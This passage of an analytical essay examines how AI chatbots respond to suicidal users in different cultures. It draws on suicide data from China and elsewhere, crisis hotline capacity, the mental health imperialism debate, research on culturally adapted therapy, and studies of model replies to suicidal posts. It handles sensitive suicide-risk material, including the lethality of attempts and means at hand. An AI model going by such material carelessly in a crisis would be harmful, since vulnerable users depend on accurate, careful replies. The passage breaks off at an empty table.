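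The gap could also be real even if Chinese people attempt suicide for the same reasons as people elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people attempt suicide in each of two countries, and in each country 600 of them have a disorder and 400 don't. In the first country, few people have anything very dangerous at hand. People with a disorder tend to plan for longer, so 5% of their attempts are fatal, compared with 1% for the others. That makes 30 deaths with a disorder and 4 without, so psychological autopsies would identify a disorder in 88% of cases. In the second country, people keep a dangerous product in the shed, and 10% of attempts are fatal regardless of planning. That makes 60 deaths with a disorder and 40 without, so the share would be only 60%.

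The numbers are invented, but the overall shares of attempts that are fatal (3.4% and 10%) fit those reported for women in rich countries and in rural China. If this explanation is right, the share of people dying by suicide in China who had a mental disorder should have risen as pesticide deaths fell, which a new national study could check. Phillips and colleagues' result, though accurate for the 1990s, would then be a poor guide to Chinese users now.

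This matters for chatbots because most users who are thinking about suicide will never die by it. The two imaginary countries have the same mix of distressed people, even though their suicide deaths are very different. So even a real difference between Chinese and American autopsy findings would not establish that users in the two countries need different replies.

### Attempts with little warning

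Some people attempt suicide without planning it, within hours or even minutes of a quarrel or a humiliation, in the West as well as in China. *Self-poisoning with pesticides in Jiangsu Province, China* suggests that some of the people in its records, especially women, may have wanted to express distress more than to die. Hospital and death records are weak evidence of motives, but the study is right to distinguish the wish to die from the danger of the act.

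Crisis rules often treat stated intent as a measure of danger. China's Measures, for example, tie the alert to it. But a woman who is furious with her husband and not sure she wants to die may be in greater danger, if she has something lethal within reach, than a man who has stated his intent but has no means at hand. A model that asked only how serious she was about dying could miss that danger.

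Impulsive attempts also weaken some of the safeguards described earlier. If someone's crisis began twenty minutes ago, there are no earlier warning signs for OpenAI's safety summaries to record, and an alert may arrive too late. That leaves the conversation itself as a safeguard. If the urge often fades, keeping someone talking for half an hour could help more than it seems to, and ending the conversation at the first sign of high risk could be the worst choice for these users. This is an inference, and trials comparing the two approaches would be better evidence.

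### Who answers the phone

Advice to see a psychiatrist is useful only where psychiatrists are available. China's national mental health survey found that most people with depression had received no treatment. Guangdong, one of the country's richest provinces, has 5.8 psychiatrists per 100,000 people, according to *听见您的心声，广东12356心理援助热线月均有效来电4.5万余通* (2026), a report by the provincial news site Southcn (南方网).

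The same report describes 12356, China's free national psychological support line. In Guangdong, more than 330 counselors staff it around the clock and take about 45,000 calls a month. If one city's counselors are busy, the system can pass the call to another city. In August 2026, 15.8% of answered calls involved a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to someone else. *这条24小时服务的热线，接住了那些最绝望的时刻* (黄, 2026) describes a hotline center with a similar share, where 64,000 of the 388,000 calls handled since 2007 were high-risk.

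So about five of every six callers to 12356 aren't in immediate danger. He Hongbo, who directs Guangdong's mental health center, wants people to call about lasting anxiety or trouble at work, not just as a last resort. A chatbot could therefore give the man who lost his job the number straight away, without deciding how suicidal he is. But it should describe the line accurately. The counselors don't diagnose or prescribe, and they involve other agencies when they think it necessary. In the city of Dongguan, these include the police. If a user confides in a chatbot because he fears the authorities, the chatbot shouldn't tell him that a call to 12356 will stay private whatever he says.

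Chatbots could also send hotlines more people than they can handle. If a chatbot had 10 million weekly users in Guangdong and OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% applied to them, that would be 15,000 people a week. If one in ten called 12356, the line would get about 6,500 more calls a month. That would raise total calls by only 14% but nearly double high-risk calls, which now number about 7,100 a month and presumably take the longest. The report gives no figure for callers who hang up before anyone answers.

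The United States has similar unknowns. KFF reports that contacts to the 988 line are still growing four years after it opened. Suicide deaths fell after 2022 and then rose by almost 250 in 2025, but those totals don't show how many people the line helped.

A chatbot that gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation relies on someone picking up. It would be safer for the chatbot to stay with the user while they call, ask whether they got through, and have another suggestion ready. This requires almost nothing extra from the developer, and it matters most where crisis lines are overstretched.

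### What stays the same

In all 21 regions of the Global Burden of Disease study, men die by suicide at a higher rate than women, and women survive many more serious attempts for each death. Worldwide, women survive about 14 attempts needing medical care for every death, and men about 4. The gap is widest in North America, at 31 for women and 6 for men. The study's abstract states that women make more such attempts in every region, but its own figures for Eastern Europe in 2021 are 204,000 attempts by men and 133,000 by women.

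The risk factors overlap heavily too. Weaver and colleagues list mental disorders, substance use, violence, isolation, poverty and easy access to lethal means. *Impact of Position in Family on Suicide* lists risk factors from Chinese studies, including mental disorders, long-term stress, low social support, earlier suicidal behavior and conflict with relatives. In Guangdong, most callers to 12356 want to talk about psychological distress or marriage and family problems.

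The questions worth asking a suicidal person therefore vary less between countries than the likely answers do. A chatbot can ask anyone what has happened, whether they are safe right now, whether something dangerous is within reach and whom they could bear to talk to. The danger and the person they name may differ between Seoul, Ohio and a village in Hunan. Some users will name their mother, but others will be in distress because of her.

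## The charge of mental health imperialism and the replies to it

A chatbot can ask everyone the same questions and still interpret the answers through ideas from one part of the world. If it tells the man who lost his job that his thoughts may be a symptom of depression, it is using a diagnosis that psychiatrists developed mainly in Europe and North America. For decades, critics have called the spread of such diagnoses to other countries mental health imperialism. They mainly criticize global mental health, a movement to widen access to care, especially in poorer countries.

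The charge combines four claims:

1. Culture shapes how people experience and express distress.
2. Western psychiatric categories carry Western assumptions, so they aren't neutral descriptions.
3. Powerful institutions and companies spread these categories around the world.
4. The spread displaces local ways of understanding distress and leaves people worse off.

Someone could accept almost all of this and still want more psychiatrists in poor countries. Vaccines also spread from rich countries through powerful institutions, and few people call that imperialism. The accusation therefore depends heavily on whether local understanding of mental health is displaced, and whether that harms anyone.

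### Neurasthenia in Hunan

Arthur Kleinman, an American psychiatrist and anthropologist, did some of the most influential research on culture and diagnosis. In 1980 he went to Changsha, China, where psychiatrists seldom diagnosed depression but often diagnosed neurasthenia, a condition whose symptoms include tiredness, headaches and insomnia.

In *Neurasthenia and depression* (1982), Kleinman describes 100 patients diagnosed with neurasthenia. By the criteria of DSM-III, the American diagnostic manual of 1980, 87 of them had major depressive disorder. But Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013) point out in *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”* that only 9% reported a depressed mood. The patients' chief complaints were headaches (90%), insomnia (78%) and dizziness (73%).

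The Chinese doctors may have missed depression because patients described only its physical symptoms. Or the American manual's criteria may have covered symptoms that these patients shared with depressed Americans, but left out what mattered most to them. When Kleinman's depressed patients took antidepressants, 70% improved substantially, which seems to support the American diagnosis, although these drugs also help people with other conditions and some people improve on a placebo. Social difficulties eased for far fewer of the patients. For three-quarters of them, the social significance of the illness mainly concerned work, and a drug can relieve symptoms without making a job more bearable.

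Kleinman warned against the category fallacy, which means applying one culture's diagnosis to another without showing that it is valid there. Careful measurement doesn't prevent this mistake, because a diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. Different interviewers may agree on who has it even though it doesn't identify a real problem for those people.

The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere imagined the error in reverse. Some South Asian men attribute tiredness and weight loss to losing semen. A South Asian psychiatrist could turn their complaints into a checklist, translate it, train interviewers to apply it consistently, and report how many Americans have the disease. The interviewers would agree on who had it, but the Americans would not know what the number meant.

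*Transcultural Psychiatry*, a history of the field, describes how the British psychiatrist Julian Leff took a Western list of emotions to non-Western communities and concluded that their languages distinguished less finely among those emotions than English did. A researcher who started with another language's list might have concluded the same about English.

Kleinman thought neurasthenia could be related to depression or another disease, or could be an accepted way of expressing distress. He didn't conclude that depression was a Western invention. So to avoid the category fallacy, anyone who applies a diagnosis in another culture must show that it is valid there, which is sometimes possible.

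### What patients say, and to whom

Andrew Ryder and colleagues (2008) compared 175 Chinese psychiatric outpatients with 107 Canadians of European descent. The answers depended on how the researchers asked.

| How patients reported symptoms | Bodily symptoms | Psychological symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| In their own words | More from Chinese patients, but the gap shrank markedly after adjusting for demographics | More from Canadians |
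| In a structured interview with a clinician | More from Chinese patients | More from Canadians |
| On a questionnaire | No clear difference | More from Canadians |

The Canadians emphasized psychological symptoms more strongly and consistently than the Chinese patients emphasized bodily ones, so if either pattern needs explaining, it may be the Canadian one. Chinese patients had no more difficulty than Canadians identifying or describing their feelings, but they tended to pay more attention to outside events than to their inner lives, which helped account for the difference in bodily symptoms.

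Dere and colleagues went through the same patients' answers symptom by symptom. When patients described their problems in their own words, Chinese patients mentioned depressed mood about as often as Canadian patients did. This is far from the 9% in Kleinman's study, and it contradicts the idea that Chinese patients won't talk about depression. The Canadian patients reported more of certain bodily symptoms, such as sleeping too much.

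The clinical setting also affects what patients mention first. Dere and colleagues cite a study of 1,146 patients in 14 countries, which found a similar balance of bodily and psychological symptoms everywhere. Patients at walk-in clinics, who had no regular doctor, were more likely to report bodily symptoms first. A chatbot with a new user is more like a walk-in clinic than a family doctor. If the user opens with headaches and bad sleep, the chatbot should probably ask about mood too, whatever country the user is in.

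These results support the claim that culture influences how people express distress, mostly in what they emphasize. They also give some support to the claim that Western categories aren't neutral, because treating low mood as the core of depression and tiredness as secondary is a choice. They don't show that the diagnosis of depression is useless in China. Generalizing is risky in any case. *Depression in the Planet's Largest Ethnic Group*, a review of earlier research, warns that people described as "the Chinese" vary considerably.

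### How a diagnosis travels

In *Afterword* (2012), the British psychiatrist Derek Summerfield calls global mental health workers the new missionaries. He cites a review of 183 studies of refugees' mental health, 80% of which relied entirely on Western questionnaires and categories. In his view, researchers who start with those categories will always find the disorders they are looking for.

His most detailed example is Latvia, where the anthropologist Vieda Skultans studied the arrival of depression as a diagnosis after the Soviet Union collapsed. Translators translated the WHO's classification of diseases into Latvian, and drug companies held conferences to teach doctors about the diagnosis. The doctors then taught their patients. Latvians had previously spoken of *nervi*, or nerves, a complaint that encouraged patients to tell the doctor about their lives and often about what was wrong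 with the country. According to Skultans, patients diagnosed with depression were more likely to blame themselves.

This is good evidence of how a diagnosis spreads, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis caused the self-blame, because Latvia was adopting capitalism at the same time. People who had just been told that their success was up to them might have blamed themselves whatever their diagnosis.

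Summerfield also describes a 2005 program for Afghan refugees in rural Australia who complained of *mualagh*, a Dari word for floating in acute uncertainty. The program taught them about depression and the safe use of antidepressants. Summerfield thinks most would have asked instead for the right to stay in Australia. He offers no survey of the refugees, but it's hard to disagree.

Mills and Fernando (2014), in *Globalising Mental Health or Pathologising the Global South?*, put more emphasis on money and power. They note that campaigns to supply psychiatric drugs reach countries where patents block access to cheaper versions of life-saving medicines. They also point to India, where, according to another critic, Bhargavi Davar, the country's own government is displacing traditional healing by increasingly outlawing it.

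### Hong Kong, Japan and Sri Lanka

The American journalist Ethan Watters brought the charge to a wide audience in *Crazy Like Us* (2010). Three of its cases are worth comparing with the underlying research.

The first is anorexia in Hong Kong, where the psychiatrist Sing Lee had treated patients who starved themselves without fear of being fat. They said they felt bloated or had no appetite. Watters argues that this changed after 1994, when a schoolgirl collapsed and died in the street and newspapers explained her illness using Western accounts of anorexia.

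Lee's research supports part of this story. In a 1993 study, 41 of 70 patients with anorexia had never shown a fear of fatness. Lee and colleagues later reported that their clinic saw about twice as many patients with eating disorders in 1998–2007 as in the decade before, and that fear of fatness had become more common among those with anorexia. But comparing two decades can't isolate the effect of one death, since dieting was also becoming more popular. Patients who feared fatness had tended to weigh more before they fell ill, so the two groups may have differed in other ways besides what they had read.

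Influence can go the other way too. Since 2013 the American manual has allowed clinicians to diagnose anorexia in people who persistently avoid gaining weight but never express a fear of it, a group that could include many of Lee's early patients.

Watters's strongest evidence about drug companies comes from Japan. Psychiatrists there had mostly used the word for depression to mean a severe illness. Around 2000, makers of newer antidepressants promoted the idea that depression was a "cold of the soul", common and easy to treat. The anthropologist Kalman Applbaum documented the campaign by interviewing people in the industry. In Japan's national patient survey, the number of people receiving care for mood disorders more than doubled between 1999 and 2008. Advertising may have persuaded some of these patients that their ordinary unhappiness was an illness, but others may have needed help for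 years.

The diagnosis of depression seemed to turn attention away from society in Latvia, but the anthropologist Junko Kitanaka found that Japanese lawyers and bereaved families used it to hold employers responsible for suicides that followed extreme overwork. In 2000 Japan's Supreme Court found the advertising company Dentsu liable in one of these cases.

In the Sri Lankan case, Watters describes foreign trauma counselors who arrived after the tsunami of December 2004 expecting an epidemic of post-traumatic stress disorder and knowing little about the country. The psychologist Gaithri Fernando had found that Sri Lankans often described the effects of war and disaster as physical pain and damaged relationships, which the standard trauma checklist mostly left out.

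Two trials provide some evidence on whether such treatment hurt anyone:

- Claudia Catani and colleagues (2009) gave 31 children in a camp either a trauma therapy or meditation and relaxation, both delivered by local counselors. Six months later, 81% of the children in the therapy group and 71% of those in the meditation group had recovered. The difference is too small to mean much with so few children, and some might have recovered without either.
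- Wietse Tol and colleagues (2012) tested a school program on 399 children in the war-affected north. It had no overall effect on trauma symptoms, depression or anxiety, though it reduced behavior problems. Girls in the program improved less on trauma symptoms than girls who were still waiting for it.

The girls' results are direct evidence of possible harm. They don't show that the program displaced a Sri Lankan way of coping, which neither trial was designed to measure.

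Evidence from several countries suggests that biological explanations of mental illness can do harm. Summerfield cites research in Australia, Germany and the United States, where the public increasingly attributes mental illness to biology but hasn't become more tolerant of people who have it. These explanations can also make people more pessimistic about recovery. A chatbot that calls suicidal thoughts a symptom of a brain disease could have this effect on users in Ohio as easily as in Riga, so exporting the explanation isn't the only problem.

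Some of Summerfield's other evidence is less convincing. In a WHO study of 15 cities, people whose doctors recognized their depression did slightly worse than people whose doctors missed it. But doctors probably notice severe depression more readily, and severely depressed people are likely to do worse.

### Untreated illness and chaining

Vikram Patel, an Indian psychiatrist and a leader of the global mental health movement, thinks leaving people without care does more harm. WHO's main program for poorer countries cites a survey in which about 80% of people with serious mental disorders in less-developed countries had received no treatment in the previous year, compared with 35% to 50% in developed countries.

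Critics reply that this "treatment gap" depends on the very diagnoses they dispute:

treatment gap = 1 − (people treated ÷ people with a disorder).

If researchers count too many people as ill, they overstate the treatment gap. Suppose they count 1,000 people as ill, of whom 200 received treatment, for a gap of 80%. If 400 of the untreated people were never ill, the true gap would be 400 out of 600, or 67%. The criticism is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but in this example it would show that there's no shortage of care only if four of every five diagnoses were wrong.

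Some of the neglect can be recognized without subtle diagnosis. In 2020 Human Rights Watch reported that families and institutions in about 60 countries chain or lock up people with mental health conditions. In its 2018 report, the Lancet Commission on global mental health, which Patel co-led, treated such abuses and the lack of care as parts of the same failure. In China, Guan Lili and colleagues (2015) followed people whom a public program had freed from restraints at home and given treatment. About nine in ten were still free in 2012.

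Summerfield has little to offer these people. He sees the strongest case for psychiatry outside the West in conditions with a clear physical cause, such as epilepsy or brain injury, and suggests that ordinary health services could handle those. That category doesn't cover someone who is chained to a bed because he hears voices.

Mills and Fernando are more careful. They warn against idealizing indigenous healing and acknowledge that some religious healing centers and psychiatric institutions are abusive. They also cite evidence in favor of religious healing centers. At a temple in Tamil Nadu, for example, researchers found that many visitors with serious mental illness improved without medication. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the temple contributed.

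### Therapies that local people deliver

Randomized trials are the best reply to the claim that Western treatments can't work elsewhere. In Uganda, Paul Bolton and colleagues (2003) first asked villagers to describe their problems in their own words and identified two local syndromes that overlapped with depression. Local people then led group therapy sessions based on an American method. The share of participants who met the criteria for major depression fell from 86% to 6.5%, compared with a fall from 94% to 54.7% among people in villages without the groups.

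Dixon Chibanda and colleagues (2016) had lay health workers in Zimbabwe offer problem-solving therapy on benches outside clinics. Many clients called their trouble *kufungisisa*, or thinking too much. Six months later, about 14% of people who had received the therapy had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of those who had received a somewhat improved version of usual care.

These differences are large, but they don't settle the argument about categories. People in the comparison groups received less attention from a sympathetic neighbor, and some critics think relationships account for most of any therapy's benefit. The trials do show that an imported method can help people who keep their own name for the problem. Chibanda and colleagues excluded people with suicidal intent, so their results provide little evidence about crises.

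The argument has often been bitter. Patel compared extreme cultural relativism to the racist ideas colonial administrators used to deny people mental health care. Critics found this astonishing, since many of them come from the countries in question. At a 2012 meeting in Montreal, Patel described power as shifting from places like Montreal to places like Delhi, according to Somatosphere's *Global Mental Health and its Discontents* (2012). At the same event, Summerfield and Suman Fernando described the field as a mainly Western enterprise driven by psychiatry and the drug industry. Both views could be partly right, because a psychiatrist in Delhi may have power over the field and still have more in common with a colleague in London than with a farmer in Bihar.

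### Chinese psychiatrists made their own choices

The history of neurasthenia makes it hard to cast China as a passive recipient of Western psychiatry. *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, traces the term to the American physician George Beard, who coined it in 1869 for an exhaustion he blamed on modern life. Neurasthenia is therefore not a purely Chinese alternative to the Western diagnosis of depression. It reached China in the early twentieth century, probably through Japan, and may have caught on because it resembled *xu*, or deficiency, a concept in traditional Chinese medicine. Soviet psychiatry later gave it further legitimacy.

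Traditional medicine has mixed origins too. Some Chinese doctors treat depression through the liver. *The Excitations and Suppressions of the Times* argues that contact with Western medicine in the early twentieth century did much to shape this approach, although it looks purely Chinese.

Kleinman's research then helped end the diagnosis he had gone to study. Many Chinese psychiatrists took his results to mean they had been misdiagnosing depression. They had spent three decades cut off from Western colleagues and wanted to catch up. Sing Lee, who described the change in 1999, also attributed it to drug company promotion and doctors' growing tendency to treat suicide as a medical matter.

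Kleinman's own collaborators, Derson Young and Xiao Shuiyuan, attacked the study in 1993 as unscientific and insisted that psychiatry should focus on the individual. Two Chinese psychiatrists were thus defending the supposedly Western position against an American who wanted more attention to Chinese society. Kleinman suspected that politics had influenced them, and compared the exchange to a political struggle session. His suspicion is understandable, because many of his patients had told him about their suffering in the Cultural Revolution. But outsiders who assume that Chinese psychiatrists can't sincerely prefer an international diagnosis are also deciding for them what counts as Chinese.

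By 1999 Kleinman thought that underdiagnosis of depression might be China's more pressing problem. He also worried that, without neurasthenia, the country would lose a way to express pain that had political causes.

In 2019 an activist group published a translation of an American psychologist's commentary and introduced the term "political depression". Chinese internet users took it up during the pandemic as a name for despair over the government's policies. Summerfield expects a psychiatric label to turn a public problem into a private one, but these users used one to link their private despair to a public problem. By 2022 the group's founder, Xiaoka, thought the phrase had become a way to attract clicks and did nothing more than describe.

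### Different patients in mind

In *Toward a New Architecture for Global Mental Health* (2014), Laurence Kirmayer and Duncan Pedersen, who studied culture and psychiatry at McGill University, think some of these views can be reconciled because the two sides often have different patients in mind. Advocates picture a man with psychosis whose family has tied him up, while critics picture a woman whose sadness has an obvious cause and who doesn't need a pill. Most people on either side would want treatment for the man, possibly with medication, and would prefer practical and social support for the woman.

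Kirmayer and Pedersen still doubt that existing diagnoses apply everywhere, and they want researchers to study the costs and benefits of indigenous healing as well as test Western treatments abroad. They would also replace campaigns that teach people about mental illness with an exchange in which professionals learn from local people too. Eaton (2019), in *Rebalancing power in global mental health*, likewise accepts the goal of wider access to care but asks who sets the field's direction.

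Suicidal people don't fit neatly into this compromise. The man who lost his job has an everyday problem and no obvious symptoms of severe mental illness, so he resembles the patients the critics have in mind. But he could die, so his case is as urgent as any the advocates have in mind. His situation can be dangerous whether or not psychiatry has the right explanation for it.

Other critics want deeper changes than adapted treatments. Bracken, Fernando and colleagues (2021), in *Decolonising the medical curriculum*, argue that psychiatry must question the origins of its basic assumptions if it is serious about confronting racism. If they're right, adding a few local phrases to a chatbot wouldn't be enough.

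### Which claims hold for chatbots

Almost all of this literature is about clinics and aid programs. Much of it therefore carries over to chatbots only by inference.

| Claim | Evidence about psychiatry | Evidence about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Culture shapes how people express distress | Well supported, mostly as a difference in emphasis | Chatbots serve the same people, so it applies to their users too |
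| Western categories aren't neutral | Well supported, though they can still be useful elsewhere | Likely, because developers and testers draw on the same professions |
| Institutions and companies spread them | Well supported | Companies clearly spread the chatbots; how strongly these promote the categories is less certain |
| Local understanding gives way | Supported in some places | Largely untested |
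| People end up worse off overall | Weak and mixed | Largely untested |

*AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026) makes the link to AI most directly. The review argues that chatbot development has largely followed Western ways of thinking, and that many African expressions of distress don't fit neatly into psychiatric categories. But it also considers chatbots a promising response to governments' underinvestment in mental health care. Low-income countries have roughly one mental health worker for every 100,000 people, compared with about 60 in high-income countries. In much of Africa, a chatbot is therefore unlikely to replace a psychiatrist, though it might replace help from a relative, a pastor or a traditional healer.

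Scale makes the charge more serious for chatbots than for clinics. In Latvia, it took translators, companies and doctors to bring the word "depression" to patients. A developer can introduce the same word to millions of people by changing one model. Summerfield contrasts global psychiatry with Dr. Juma, a healer in a South African township who promises to treat almost anything, but only for local people whose culture he shares. A general chatbot also takes on almost any problem, but it lacks his local knowledge. But a developer who finds a harmful default can correct it for everyone at once, much faster than a country can retrain its doctors.

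The effect of English-heavy training is harder to judge. English made up nearly 90% of the training text for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, though companies seldom publish such figures. But much of the English on the internet comes from India, Nigeria and the Philippines, and plenty of Chinese writing uses international psychiatric terms. The models in Sakai and colleagues' study also did not default to typically Western symptoms when the prompt left out nationality.

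Individualist advice seems to depend on language as well. Jackson Lu and colleagues (2025) gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's Ernie in English and Chinese. Both models' answers favored independence more in English and ties with other people more in Chinese. An English-speaking user in Lagos or Manila might therefore get more individualist advice than a Chinese speaker using the same company's model.

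In a crisis, a chatbot's individualism would probably show more in how it discusses a family conflict than in its referrals. The American models that Santos and colleagues tested readily suggested turning to friends and relatives. A model could do that and still tell the man who lost his job that his parents' opinion of him shouldn't matter. Some users would find this freeing, while others would conclude that the chatbot hadn't understood them.

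Chatbot users also have more choice than the people in many of the critics' examples. Summerfield says that other people's mental states are none of psychiatry's business unless they invite it in, and someone who opens a chatbot has, in a sense, done so. But Summerfield adds that even people who ask for help may not want mental health care. A user who wants to discuss his debts, for example, may not want a paragraph about depression.

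*The Typing Cure* (2024) draws on interviews with 21 people from diverse backgrounds who had used chatbots for support. It describes how they actively chose roles for the chatbots and worked around cultural limitations. But people who tried a chatbot once and found it useless would be less likely to appear in a study like this.

A trial could test displacement directly. Researchers could recruit people with mild distress who use a local term for it, such as *kufungisisa*. Half would use a chatbot that kept that term, and half one that replaced it with "depression". A month later, the researchers could ask how each person explained the problem, whom they had talked to and whether they felt better. If the second group had adopted the new word, stopped confiding in relatives and felt worse, the result would support the critics. If they had adopted it and felt better, the charge of imperialism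 would be harder to justify.

### A Chinese model abroad

Critics developed the charge against Western psychiatry, but it can apply equally to non-Western exporters. If a clinic in Nairobi used a Chinese model whose advice to users was to put their parents' feelings first, Kenyans could object to its foreign assumptions just as they might object to those of an American model.

A Chinese model may not export a distinctively Chinese view of distress. DeepSeek's crisis replies in English referred users to much the same people as American models did, and the criteria in the Chinese test PsyCrisis came from the WHO and American psychology journals. A Kenyan user of a Chinese chatbot might therefore receive Western psychiatry through China, much as China once received the Western diagnosis of neurasthenia through Japan.

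Politics could make more of a difference. Summerfield objects to Western psychiatry for moving distress from the public world into the individual's mind. A model that avoided criticism of officials and dealt only with the user's feelings would do the same thing for another reason. But the caution Pan and Xu found on Chinese politics may not extend to a complaint about a Kenyan governor. Researchers could test this by giving the models matched messages that blame officials in each country.

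China's companion Measures wouldn't protect the Kenyan user, who would also have little influence over a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco. If the developer had published the model's weights, a Kenyan clinic could at least retrain the model on how its own patients talk about distress. The clinic would need the patients' permission, as well as money and staff that a poorly funded clinic may not have to spare.

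## When adapting to culture becomes stereotyping

A Kenyan clinic that retrained a chatbot for its own patients would be adapting it to their culture, which is roughly what many critics of exported psychiatry want. The clinic knows its patients, whereas a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco has to guess what millions of strangers believe about family, illness and shame.

### Four things a chatbot can adapt

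People use "cultural adaptation" for at least four different changes to a reply, and each depends on knowing something different about the user.

| What changes | Example | What the chatbot must know | If it guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local services | A Polish crisis line for someone in Warsaw | Where the user is | The user may have nobody to call |
| Language and idiom | Recognizing a Swahili expression for despair | How speakers of that language talk about distress | It may miss the danger |
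| Explanations of distress | Discussing suffering as a test of faith | What the user thinks is wrong | The user gets someone else's account of their life |
| Values | Giving weight to a duty to parents | What the user thinks they owe, and to whom | The advice may send them back to people who hurt them |

Most developers adapt no more than a chatbot's language. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* reviewed 52 studies and found that only a quarter explicitly adapted a chatbot to a culture. Most of the multilingual chatbots offered little beyond translation.

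*YAQIN* (Zaraket and Mougenot, 2026) describes a chatbot and journal for Muslim women in Britain that draws on Islamic ideas about the mind. In its example, an imaginary student named Lina finds that prayer calms her before exams but can't explain this to her therapist. The tool presents her prayers as a breathing and recitation exercise, which the therapist can work with. Only four Muslim women and one mental health expert tested the prototype, so it is too early to know whether it helps. A general chatbot that took the same Islamic approach with every user named Fatima would be stereotyping, because those users, unlike women who download YAQIN, would not have chosen it.

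Values are the hardest thing to adapt safely. If the man who lost his job wrote in Chinese, a chatbot tuned to "Chinese family values" might tell him that his parents have a right to know. But he has said only that he is afraid to tell them. He may believe he has a duty to his parents and feel ashamed of failing it, or he may have spent years trying to get free of it.

### Does adapted treatment work better?

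The best evidence on cultural adaptation comes from psychotherapy. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) pooled 78 studies with 13,998 participants, nearly all from ethnic minorities in the United States or from non-Western countries. Culturally adapted programs outperformed the alternatives by 0.67 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but the alternative was often no treatment.

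A fairer test compares an adapted treatment with the same treatment left unadapted. Here the advantage was a respectable 0.52, meaning the average person in the adapted group did better than about 70% of the other group. But only about ten studies (13%) made this comparison, and they included such things as social skills training for teenagers. Hall and colleagues also saw signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They calculated that it would take 1,055 unpublished studies showing no effect to shrink the overall result to almost nothing. This makes a true effect of zero unlikely, but the effect could still be much smaller than published.

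Later reviews are less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 trials of adapted versions of this therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The adapted versions reduced anxiety by 0.86 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 1.66. For depression and post-traumatic stress, the benefit was not statistically significant. Only four of the trials compared the adapted therapy with another active treatment. *Culturally Responsive Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Ethnically Diverse Populations* (2023) concludes that the standard therapy works for ethnic minorities and that support for adapting it is mixed. Hall and colleagues likewise knew of no evidence that unadapted treatments fail.

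Chatbot developers have no way to know which cultural adaptations help most. Beck Institute's *Culturally Adapted CBT Shows Superior Outcomes for Depression and Anxiety* summarizes a 2026 review of 41 earlier reviews, which sorted adaptations into 14 categories. The earlier reviews covered an average of about five categories each, and no study had measured which were most effective. The whole benefit might come from translation and better examples, which carry little risk of stereotyping, or from changes to explanations and values, which carry a high risk.

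It isn't clear that more adaptation is better. *Cultural challenges for adapting behavioral intervention frameworks* found an average benefit across 24 meta-analyses but no clear effect of the extent of adaptation. *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders* did find larger effects with more adaptation, but it included few studies. It covers self-help programs, which are more like chatbots than therapy is. Its most thoroughly adapted program, a Chinese version of an Australian course for depression, reduced symptoms by 1.41 standard deviations, close to the 1.27 for the Australian original in a separate study.

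Very little of this research concerns suicide. Two exceptions among Hall and colleagues' 78 studies are a school curriculum for Zuni teenagers in New Mexico and a group program for suicidal African American women who had experienced abuse. Both programs began with the community's own concerns rather than a treatment from elsewhere. Neither study compared its program with an unadapted version, and both programs lasted far longer than one conversation with a chatbot.

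### Complaints in both directions

Users notice when advice doesn't fit their culture. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) describe a two-day workshop on the American West Coast with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino people aged 18 to 24. Participants tried ChatGPT on problems such as social anxiety and parental pressure, and complained of "textbook" answers. One international student from Asia described burnout tied to her parents' sacrifices. ChatGPT recommended self-care, which she thought treated a family and cultural problem as a purely individual one. Another participant objected when it suggested confiding in a friend, because this assumed a culture where mental health is easy to talk about.

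But ChatGPT's more specific answers sometimes relied on wrong assumptions about the user. The student with burnout had given her age, gender and country of origin at the start. She was neither an immigrant nor the child of immigrants, but ChatGPT described her as an immigrant building a life in a new country and offered advice suited to the children of immigrants.

If a developer responded to the first complaint by having the chatbot assume more about people's backgrounds, it would get more of the second. Participants wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions instead. One team designed a questionnaire about ethnicity, household, values and subjects to avoid, and the chatbot would remember the answers.

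Sehgal, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 362 Indians aged 12 to 23 and interviewed 14. One interviewee had found a helpline that turned out to be in California. Another said that exams, relationships and money problems are different for an Indian than for an American or an Australian. Both complaints favor adapting to local culture, but the study also shows how a developer could do this badly. About 64% of respondents considered their parents supportive, yet 63% rarely or never discussed mental health with their families, and only one interviewee felt comfortable confiding in her parents. A chatbot that had learned that Indians value family might direct a teenager to parents she isn't comfortable confiding in.

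Both studies used small or self-selected groups, and neither observed people in a suicidal crisis. The Indian survey was in English, so it probably missed many of the people English-language chatbots serve worst.

### One added sentence

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAlssionate Other*, tested how models respond when a suicidal person mentions their identity. The researchers collected 654 Reddit posts expressing suicidal thoughts, 153 about loneliness with no mention of suicide, and 500 about self-harm from another dataset. They excluded posts that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality or similar details. They then added one short sentence, such as "I'm Black", to the start of each post and changed nothing else.

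Each post appeared in 16 versions. In nine, the writer had a marginalized identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant), and in four, a majority one (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). In two more, the writer was a student or a teacher, to check whether any personal detail would have the same effect. The last version added no personal detail. Six models answered every version under two sets of instructions, giving about 250,000 replies.

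When the models had a simple instruction to be helpful and empathetic, the added sentence made little difference to safety. Whether the identity was marginalized or not, each model's rate of recognizing suicide risk varied by no more than two percentage points, as did its rate of giving crisis resources. Refusal rates were also within two points in all but one comparison. The choice of model mattered far more. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini recognized the risk in about half of its replies, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in at least 96%.

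The explanations changed more. Another model, GPT-5 nano, judged whether each reply presented the writer's identity as a cause of their distress without any evidence in the post.

| Model | Nine marginalized identities, average | Four majority identities, average | No identity given | Immigrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
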